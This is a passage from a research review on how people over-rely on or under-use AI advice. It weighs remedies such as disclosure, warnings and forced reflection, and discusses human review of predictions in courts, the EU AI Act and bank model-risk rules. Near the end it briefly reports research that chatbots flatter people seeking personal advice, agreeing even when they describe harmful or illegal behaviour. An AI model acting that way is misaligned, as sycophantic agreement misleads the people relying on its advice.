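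The effects of these remedies are also evidence for or against the four explanations for reliance. If people expect too much of AI, telling them its accuracy or showing them its errors should help. If they have doubts but don't act on them, paying them or having them pause to think should help, even though neither gives them new information about the AI. If people defer to AI predictions regardless of their record, none of these remedies should do much. And if people already use weak predictions sensibly, there is little to fix, and most remedies will make their judgments less accurate.

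### Telling people how accurate the AI is

In the lie-detection experiment, disclosure reduced switching to the AI by 8 points when the AI was right 20% of the time, and hardly changed it when the AI was right 60% of the time. A good remedy should have roughly this effect, and the result supports the view that people expect too much of AI.

The wording of the figure may matter too. In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students played clinicians and judged whether invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. Each sample came with a label from a simulated AI, which was right for 50 samples and wrong for ten. Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten samples, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had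 read no figure.

The gap between the two wordings could be due to chance. Only the difference between "20% wrong" and no figure was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the trials with AI.

All three groups did equally well on the samples where the AI was right. However, people can do this task almost perfectly alone, so someone who ignored the AI altogether would also have classified those samples correctly. The experiment therefore could not detect a loss from rejecting good advice.

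The figure may not have worked by lowering people's expectations. After the task, the group without a figure estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than the informed groups' estimates of 27% and 35%. The uninformed students had evidently noticed plenty of errors, yet they made more mistakes in the second half of the assisted trials than in the first. Mentioning errors at the start may simply have given the other groups a reason to keep looking at the samples. A failure to act on doubts would explain these results at least as well as excessive expectations would.

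### Showing people the outcomes

In the laboratory, feedback strongly affects how people use advice. When Jones and colleagues showed students the correct answers, fewer students abandoned a confident, correct answer to follow an adviser with a bad record, but more did so to follow an adviser with a good record. Students learned from the feedback how reliable the adviser was, but not how to tell whether its latest answer was right.

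Real forecasts rarely give people feedback this clear. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no forecasts, and someone wants to know whether it is right 60% of the time or is no better than a coin toss. They will credit it with skill only if its score is one that a coin-flipper would reach less than 5% of the time, and they want an 80% chance of recognising a real 60% forecaster. The number of resolved forecasts they need is

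n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

or roughly 150, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Out of 150 forecasts, a coin-flipper gets 75 right on average and the 60% forecaster 90, and the pass mark is 86.

This takes nearly three years at one forecast a week and more than twelve at one a month, and the developer will probably have replaced the model long before twelve years pass. The calculation also assumes that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. Ten forecasts about ten share prices in the same month may all fail because of one crash, in which case the user learns little more from them than from a single forecast.

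Large differences in accuracy take far fewer forecasts to detect. On the same terms, eight forecasts are enough to distinguish a forecaster who is right 90% of the time from one who is right half the time, with a pass mark of seven correct. This is why a handful of questions can be enough in an experiment whose adviser is always right or always wrong. Most users face a harder comparison, because they want to know whether the AI is better than they are. Someone who knows they are right 60% of the time needs about 580 outcomes to recognise an AI that is right 65% of the time.

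Single outcomes can also mislead. If an AI puts the chance of rain at 70% and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. People who count it as an error will abandon good forecasters, much as interim returns seem to have discouraged Merkle's investors from following sound recommendations.

A developer or research group can avoid the delay by scoring thousands of forecasts at once. The user then gets an accuracy figure instead of feedback, and can't be sure it applies to their question.

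### Paying people to be right

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received both payment and feedback rejected about twice as many of the AI's wrong answers and followed slightly more of its right ones. Few interventions do this well on both counts, but the payment may not explain the improvement. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment alone, most of the reliance on a bad AI remained.

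Paying people for correct answers can get them to use knowledge they already have, so the success of payment supports the idea that people don't act on their doubts. But payment can't help them recognise an error they lack the knowledge or skill to spot. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, offered all their participants a bonus for correct answers. On hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, when ordinary AI advice was wrong and differed from participants' own answers, they still followed it 56% of the time.

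A bonus also makes the most sense for people who don't bear the consequences of their decisions. An investor choosing a fund for their own savings already has far more money at stake than these experimenters offered.

### General warnings

A general warning is easy to give, but the evidence on it is mixed. In their second experiment, with 198 people, Vicente and Matute told half the participants once, before the task, that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Warned participants misclassified 17% of the samples the AI got wrong, and unwarned participants about 30%. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the samples the AI got wrong, unwarned participants 35%, and a group that had no AI only 4%.

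When everyone then worked without the AI, the error rates were 15% for people who had used it after reading the warning, 24% for those who had used it without the warning, and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, because the warned group was no longer significantly worse than the group that never used the AI, while the unwarned group was. But this is weak support, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly.

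*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports a more demanding test, because people could lose by rejecting good advice. In four small experiments with 131 people in total, participants classified geometric shapes or judged whether pictures were real photographs, first alone and later with a simulated AI. Before the second session, half read instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The instructions reduced the harm from wrong advice by too little to distinguish from zero, and they caused a small but statistically reliable reduction in the benefit from right advice. Only one of the four experiments showed any overall gain from the instructions.

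Reminding people to verify AI advice each time they see it may work better than reminding them once at the start. Bo and colleagues split 400 people into four groups. Everyone answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the LSAT questions, this group rejected wrong advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% in the group without reminders. It followed right advice 71% of the time, compared with 66%.

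Both numbers improved, but the result is fragile. It comes from two questions, and the reminder didn't reliably improve people's choices about the jars. Across the two tasks, Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of how well people separated right advice from wrong. Only this one was significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in twelve could easily happen by chance. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that never changes, as many chatbot users presumably have.

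### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who commit to an answer before they see the AI's have to use what they know. In the tissue experiments, people without the AI classified 96% of the critical samples correctly, but when a wrong label appeared together with the sample, people went along with it about a third of the time. This suggests that if they had answered first, nearly all of them would have reached the right answer before they saw the label.

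People who answer first might still not keep their answers. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues always answered first, but after a minute's conversation many gave up answers they had been almost sure of. Everyone in the study by Bo and colleagues also answered first, which the researchers describe as a way to make people think even without another intervention.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may keep their own answers too often. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people whose first choice conflicted with the AI's advice rejected the advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, but adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right. These figures don't include a comparison group that saw the AI's advice immediately, so they don't show how much of the reluctance to switch comes from answering first. People also give too little weight to advice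 from humans.

### Delays and forced reflection

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgments. Researchers in human-computer interaction adapted the idea into cognitive forcing functions, features that slow people down or make them think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The best-known early test is a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), that study found that forcing people to think reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

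Later work has looked more closely at whether people still follow good advice. One group in the study by Bo and colleagues saw GPT-4o's reasoning without its final answer, so they had to work out what it was recommending. On the LSAT questions, they rejected wrong advice 63% of the time, compared with 44% for ordinary advice. They followed right advice 58% of the time, compared with 66%, though this difference could be chance. On the jar task, if any movement toward the advice counts as following it, they resisted bad advice 43% of the time, compared with 15% for ordinary advice, but followed good advice only 67% of the time, compared with 91%. They also spent much longer on the task.

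If both kinds of mistake matter equally, this trade is worth making for the LSAT questions when more than about 30% of the conflicting advice is wrong, and for the jars when more than about 46% is bad. The threshold is higher for someone who only cares about getting the LSAT questions right, because each question has five options and rejecting a wrong answer doesn't help if their own answer is also wrong.

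People relied less on good advice as well as bad, so these results don't look like people finally acting on well-founded doubts. On the jars, people had to finish the AI's calculation themselves, and some probably decided it wasn't worth the effort.

Reflection may work better when people have something specific to reflect on. The University of Göttingen's *How Reflection Enhances Task Factuality in the Use of Large Language Models* describes a study in which people produced more factual work when they questioned their own assumptions and the language model argued against them. This improvement could come from rejecting more errors or from using more good suggestions, which would call for different intervention designs.

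### Explanations

On average, explanations don't seem to help people reject wrong AI advice, though they should help those who would reject it if they could see what was wrong. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Four of the datasets used by Berger and colleagues included a total of 16 versions with explanations, which did not consistently improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Expert dermatologists who saw explanations did no better than those who saw advice alone.

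Experts in the subject can have this problem too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are computer-checkable statements about what a piece of code does. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall.

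Explanations help when they reveal that the answer is wrong. In one experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. Consistent explanations for wrong answers lack this clue, so explanations may help less as models get better at writing.

Telling people what information an AI used may be more useful than explaining its reasoning. In demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people predicted better once they could see which inputs the algorithm had used.

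### Training and AI literacy

If people rely on bad predictions because they misunderstand AI, those who understand it better should be harder to mislead. Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, tested this with people who could program. For each of three tasks, according to the study's protocol, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, participants would write code, see code from GitHub's Copilot assistant, and have a chance to revise their own. They would then learn how well both versions had worked. For one group, Copilot's code for the second task would refer to data columns that didn't exist.

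People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire took less of the advice in general, and the difference was largest when the advice was bad. So literacy went with more distrust as well as with being better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment only measured literacy, so it can't show that teaching it would have the same effect.

Teaching people about AI can also make them rely on it more. The protocol cites an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about how AI works handed decisions to it 14 points more often. This probably helped them, since the AI raised their performance on average. In the two-box money game, where the AI predicted nothing, people who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to give up the sure dollar.

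The evidence is stronger for training people in how to combine predictions than for general knowledge of AI. Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced people's errors by steering them away from simple averaging.

### Taking the combination out of people's hands

These remedies all leave the final decision to a person who has seen the AI's answer, whereas the hybrid confirmation tree hides that answer from everyone who judges the case. A person and the AI first judge the case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

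The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person only has to work on disputed cases. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases where both people are right. The second covers cases where exactly one of them is right, so the AI's vote decides. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than either a person or the AI alone. If each person is right only 60% of the time, the tree's accuracy falls to 74.4%, which is worse than using the AI alone.

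Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on their ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They simulated the tree's decisions by taking judgments that people had already made without AI, pairing them in every possible way, and working out what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

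The second person accepted more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, than people who received it directly. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the same advice directly adopted it 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received it as advice. People and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so a second opinion often repeats the AI's mistake.

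The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Compared with ordinary advice, it scored 10.4 points higher when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same for other systems, the tree would do better than ordinary advice only if the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. It is therefore a good remedy for people ignoring good advice, but not for people relying on predictions they know are bad.

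The comparison also slightly favours the tree, because the tree uses a second person's work in 22% to 49% of cases and the ordinary method doesn't. An organisation that can afford the extra person could use its best people for the disputed cases, which improved the results considerably. In practice, unlike the people in the datasets, they would know that they see only disputed cases, and this might change how they judge.

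A decision tree that branches on whether the person and the AI agree makes little sense for numerical forecasts, because two estimates almost never match exactly. Instead, the person can record an estimate before seeing the AI's, and a computer can average the two with weights based on past accuracy. Setting those weights again requires a long record of past forecasts.

The table compares the remedies. The figures for payment include the effect of feedback, and the evidence for answering first has no comparison group.

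| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy disclosure | Bhattacharya and colleagues; Vicente and Matute | Errors fell from 29% to 13% with "20% wrong" | No loss found, but the task was easy to do alone | Measuring accuracy on similar questions |
| Outcome feedback | Jones and colleagues | Following fell from 48% to 21% after a bad record, but rose from 38% to 67% after a good one | Not tested on confident, correct answers | About 150 outcomes to recognise a 60% forecaster |
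| Payment | Shaw and Nave | Rejection rose from 20% to 42% | Following rose from 88% to 92% | The bonus and extra effort |
| Warning at the start | Vicente and Matute; *Interacting with fallible AI* | Clear benefit in one experiment, little or none in the others | Slight loss | Almost none |
| Reminder on every answer | Bo and colleagues | Rejection rose from 44% to 56% on LSAT questions | Following rose from 66% to 71%, possibly by chance | Little time, but may wear off |
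| Answering first | Berger and colleagues | People rejected 80% | People adopted only 34% | Two judgments per question |
| Withholding the AI's final answer | Bo and colleagues | Rejection rose from 44% to 63% on LSAT questions | Following fell from 66% to 58%, possibly by chance, and from 91% to 67% on the jars | Much more time |
| Explanations | Berger and colleagues; Kaufman and Murali | No consistent change | No consistent change | Reading time |
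| AI literacy | Leffrang and colleagues | More literate people took less | They took less of this too, by a smaller margin | Training, whose effect the study didn't test |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Berger and colleagues | Rejection was 47%, against 80% with ordinary advice | Acceptance was 71%, against 34% | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases |

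## What the experiments mean for human oversight of AI predictions

Many organisations, and some laws, rely on a person to check an AI system's predictions before anyone acts on them. Much like a participant in the experiments, this reviewer sees advice and decides whether to follow it. A reviewer who accepts every prediction has no effect on the decisions, and one who overrides too many correct predictions makes the decisions worse.

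### When a reviewer improves a prediction

Let a be the AI's accuracy, f the share of its right predictions that the reviewer overrides, and h the share of its wrong predictions that the reviewer corrects. Accuracy after review is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first term counts the right predictions that survive the review, and the second counts the wrong ones that the reviewer puts right. Review raises accuracy only if

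(1 − a)h > a·f

A reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy only if their probability of correcting a wrong prediction, divided by their probability of overriding a right one, is larger than the odds that the AI is right. This ratio must be above 4 if the AI is right 80% of the time, and above 19 if it is right 95% of the time.

In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people could ask ChatGPT about short puzzles. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers, so f, the share of right answers they rejected, was 0.073. They rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers, so h, the share of wrong answers they corrected, was at most 0.202, and lower if some of them replaced one wrong answer with another. Reviewers with these rates improve accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy is below h/(f + h), or about 73%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, then in every hundred answers they keep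 74.2 of the 80 right ones and correct at most 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to at most about 78%.

The table also shows people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment who received payment and feedback. They overrode 8% of right answers and rejected 42% of wrong ones, which moves the break-even point to 84%.

| AI alone | After review at the first experiment's rates | After review at the rates with payment and feedback |
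|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 72% |
| 70% | 71% | 77% |
| 80% | 78% | 82% |
| 90% | 85% | 87% |

A useful reviewer can therefore become harmful when the developer improves the model, even if the reviewer works as well as before. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

The condition gives equal weight to correcting a wrong prediction and overriding a right one. If a correction does more good than a wrongful override does harm, review can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. At the first experiment's rates, a correction has to do about 1.4 times as much good as a wrongful override does harm when the AI is 80% accurate, and almost seven times as much when it is 95% accurate.

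Reviewing fewer predictions may work better. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time on the 60% of cases where it is confident and 57.5% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If the reviewer sees only the less confident cases and has the same f and h as before, accuracy rises to about 82%. This requires a confidence score that separates correct predictions from errors well. It also assumes the reviewer does no worse on hard cases than on easy ones, which is optimistic.

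In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe a method with a similar division of labour. The machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system accepts it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people choose more accurately from the set than from all possible answers.

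### Why professionals may do better or worse

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the AI's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give anyway. Professionals will encounter other errors, and some will be easier to catch. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant has just lost their job, while the bank's model still uses last month's salary. Information like this lets a reviewer correct more wrong predictions without overriding more right ones.

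Other differences make the task harder for professionals. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, but a reviewer whose system is wrong one time in fifty may go all morning without seeing an error. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan who studies government algorithms, told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

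People who reject more of an AI's errors may also reject more of its right answers. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, some of which include dermatologists, the AI alone was right 77% of the time. If people who agreed with the AI from the start kept their answer, the reported rates imply that people corrected about 45% of the AI's errors, more than twice the share that Shaw and Nave's participants corrected. But they also overrode about 18% of its right answers, so accuracy after review was only about 74%.

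An organisation can't assume that f and h from any of these studies describe its own staff. It could measure both by giving reviewers old cases whose outcomes it already knows, along with the system's original predictions. Preferably, these cases would be mixed with live ones so that the reviewers don't change how they work.

### Judges and risk scores

The best field evidence comes from courts, where the problem was not that judges followed predictions too closely. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a statistical score of how likely some offenders were to commit another crime. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation to keep them out of prison or jail, but judges still made the final decision.

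Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose risk scores fell just above or just below the cutoff for recommending diversion from incarceration. These defendants were nearly identical apart from the recommendation, so a difference in their sentences shows its effect. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion avoided incarceration.

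The scores didn't have the effects the state had hoped for. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same overall, because heavier sentences for people with high scores offset lighter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Much of the explanation is that judges had goals besides accurate prediction. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants got high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, it rose by 15 percentage points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the recommendations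 would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

Under the formula for f and h, many of these lenient decisions would count as errors. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old with a high score will probably reoffend and still think that prison is the wrong sentence. When a decision depends on values as well as a forecast, human review can lower predictive accuracy and still serve its purpose. Review can also allow other preferences to affect decisions. Judges were more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward black defendants with the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

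Giving these scores limited weight may also have been sensible. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own prediction models explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though such scores could still sort many defendants by risk.

The state's guidelines allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores but made no provision for shorter sentences for low scores. Yet sex offenders' sentences fell on average after the state introduced the scores. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they suffer more from releasing someone who reoffends than from imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. The researchers hypothesize that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. If they are right, officials may follow a prediction partly because it is easy to defend afterwards, whatever they think of its accuracy.

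### Whether oversight rules protect poor systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green's main objection is that the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security about faulty or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

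One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and expected judges to use their own discretion. If judges can't tell which scores are wrong, their discretion is a weak reason to allow the tool.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators of automated systems have caught errors in several studies. Green himself reports such a case from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many mistaken risk scores. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight can reduce risk if the overseer meets four conditions:

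- They have the power to change what happens.
- They know enough about the situation to see what needs changing.
- They have enough control over their own attention and actions to follow through.
- They want to reduce the risk.

The knowledge condition is usually the hardest to meet for predictions. A caseworker can notice that a risk score relies on another family's records, but nobody can look up whether a child will come to harm next year. So people can oversee a prediction's inputs fairly well while still being poor at judging the prediction itself.

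The reply weakens Green's claim about what people can do but not his claim about what the rules accomplish, because a rule that only requires a person to be present doesn't ensure any of the four conditions. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works. He would then submit both to democratic public review. Estimates of f and h for the actual reviewers would be useful evidence.

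### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in explicitly mentioning overreliance on AI. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes certain uses in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. It also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

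Under Article 14(4)(b), the people who oversee such a system must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the system's output. This appears to be the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Automation bias is also the only psychological bias the Act mentions.

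The provision requires only awareness of the bias, and the mixed results of general warnings give little reason to expect that awareness will reduce it. A provider might meet the requirement with a paragraph in the manual while reviewers accept as many wrong predictions as before.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty to enable awareness of overreliance falls only on providers. Overreliance happens at the organisation that uses the system, where workload, motivation and management contribute to it along with the system's design. The Act does separately require these organisations, which it calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

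Enforcement will be difficult because accepting a wrong prediction doesn't prove bias. The reviewer may have considered it carefully and reached the same mistaken conclusion, and for many decisions nobody knows the correct answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that inspectors can check documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy against fixed standards, but can't easily check the effectiveness of oversight in the same way. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give inspectors something more specific to look for.

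These requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those in courts, schools and lending, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the whole set of requirements that includes Article 14.

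### Forecasts inside banks

American bank supervisors put more weight on people who test the model than on the person reading each forecast. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers models that turn data into estimates, such as forecasts of loan losses.

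The central idea is "effective challenge", critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. These are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. People who use a model should understand its limitations, and a bank should consider fresh analysis before extending a model to a new purpose. Banks should also compare a model's outputs with what later happened, and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model when its errors exceed limits they have set. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even those who keep their code secret.

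A bank can score many thousands of past loans at once, so it doesn't face the long wait for feedback that a single loan officer would. It could use the same records to check whether staff improve the forecasts when they override them. The agencies recommend a similar check for models that depend heavily on expert judgment, using outcomes to help evaluate the experts.

These recommendations are not enforceable, however. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from them, although they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. Banks must choose suitable controls for these themselves. The most detailed guidance therefore doesn't cover the systems most like those in the recent experiments on persuasion.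 According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### Decisions that someone else will check

Managers use forecasts both to decide what to do and to report figures to outsiders, and reporting makes them more accountable. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) tested whether this difference changes how people treat an algorithm. Their participants were members of the public, not managers. Each imagined owning a house, looked at photographs, details and the prices of similar houses, and estimated its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell (an operating decision), while others had to state it on an application for a small business loan (a reporting decision).

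Participants then saw a valuation from either an algorithm called eValEstate or an estate agent called Val Jones, and gave a final estimate. Some also read the adviser's accuracy rate, which was high but not perfect. The researchers measured the weight of advice.

For the decision to sell, giving people the accuracy rate increased their reliance on both advisers. For the loan application, it still increased reliance on the estate agent but increased reliance on the algorithm much less. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny examine their sources more critically, and that a figure below 100% draws more attention to the algorithm's errors than to a person's.

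When people were not given an accuracy rate, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the sale. The researchers attribute this to the appeal of seeming objective. In a further experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate. Low risk scores may have given judges in Virginia similar political cover. Someone who has to justify a number may choose the source that is easiest to defend, and an algorithm with no published error rate can look easier to defend than one whose errors are on record.

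A company that wants its staff to be sceptical of a forecast therefore can't assume that making them accountable will be enough. Publishing the forecast's error rate with it may help. But the experiment didn't test whether people gave either adviser the right weight, and experienced accountants might respond differently from people valuing an imaginary house.

### Advice about one's own life

A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job is the only one reviewing its advice. The AI Act's duties for deployers don't cover personal, non-professional use. There is usually no record of how the chatbot's advice worked out for others, and feedback is incomplete because someone who stays never learns how leaving would have gone. Without feedback, the students Jones and colleagues tested followed bad advisers as readily as good ones.

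*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of what people do with such advice. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from a language model and should be treated with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice.

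In the control group, 59.5% of people also reported following the chatbot's advice, because it offered suggestions even in conversations about hobbies. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the rate by 16 percentage points. These figures are self-reported, and following advice could mean anything from taking a walk to changing careers. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot's advice more readily than a friend's.

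Participants followed high-stakes advice in more than 60% of cases, which didn't differ reliably from the rate for trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But they didn't vary the stakes experimentally. A serious problem is also a good reason to follow sound advice, and the advice seems to have been mostly safe. An automatic filter replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, and a later inspection found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages had contained potentially harmful advice.

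Following the advice didn't make people noticeably better off than talking about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and two to three weeks later the two groups' well-being didn't differ. People who followed the advice did improve more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who were already prepared to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

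Chatbots may also give people too little new information. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, which found that chatbots tend to agree with people who ask for personal advice, even when those people describe harmful or illegal behaviour. This agreement adds no information, but it can still make people surer of their decisions.

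*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. That reluctance gives people some protection against badly argued advice, but not against bad advice with a plausible argument.

Much AI advice is good when judged by its content. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts rated language models' advice on well-being above the most popular replies on Reddit. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI financial advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending that are optimal in standard economic models. The advice was weaker on adjusting spending after a loss of income and drawing down savings in retirement.

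In simulations described by Stanford's business school, most users over 30 built up meaningful savings by following an AI's advice, and many retired with more than $1 million. Around 40% of the real people who had written the questions had less than $10,000 saved. But the simulated users did what the AI recommended, and real people would have to keep doing so for decades, including in the years when their income falls and the advice is weakest.
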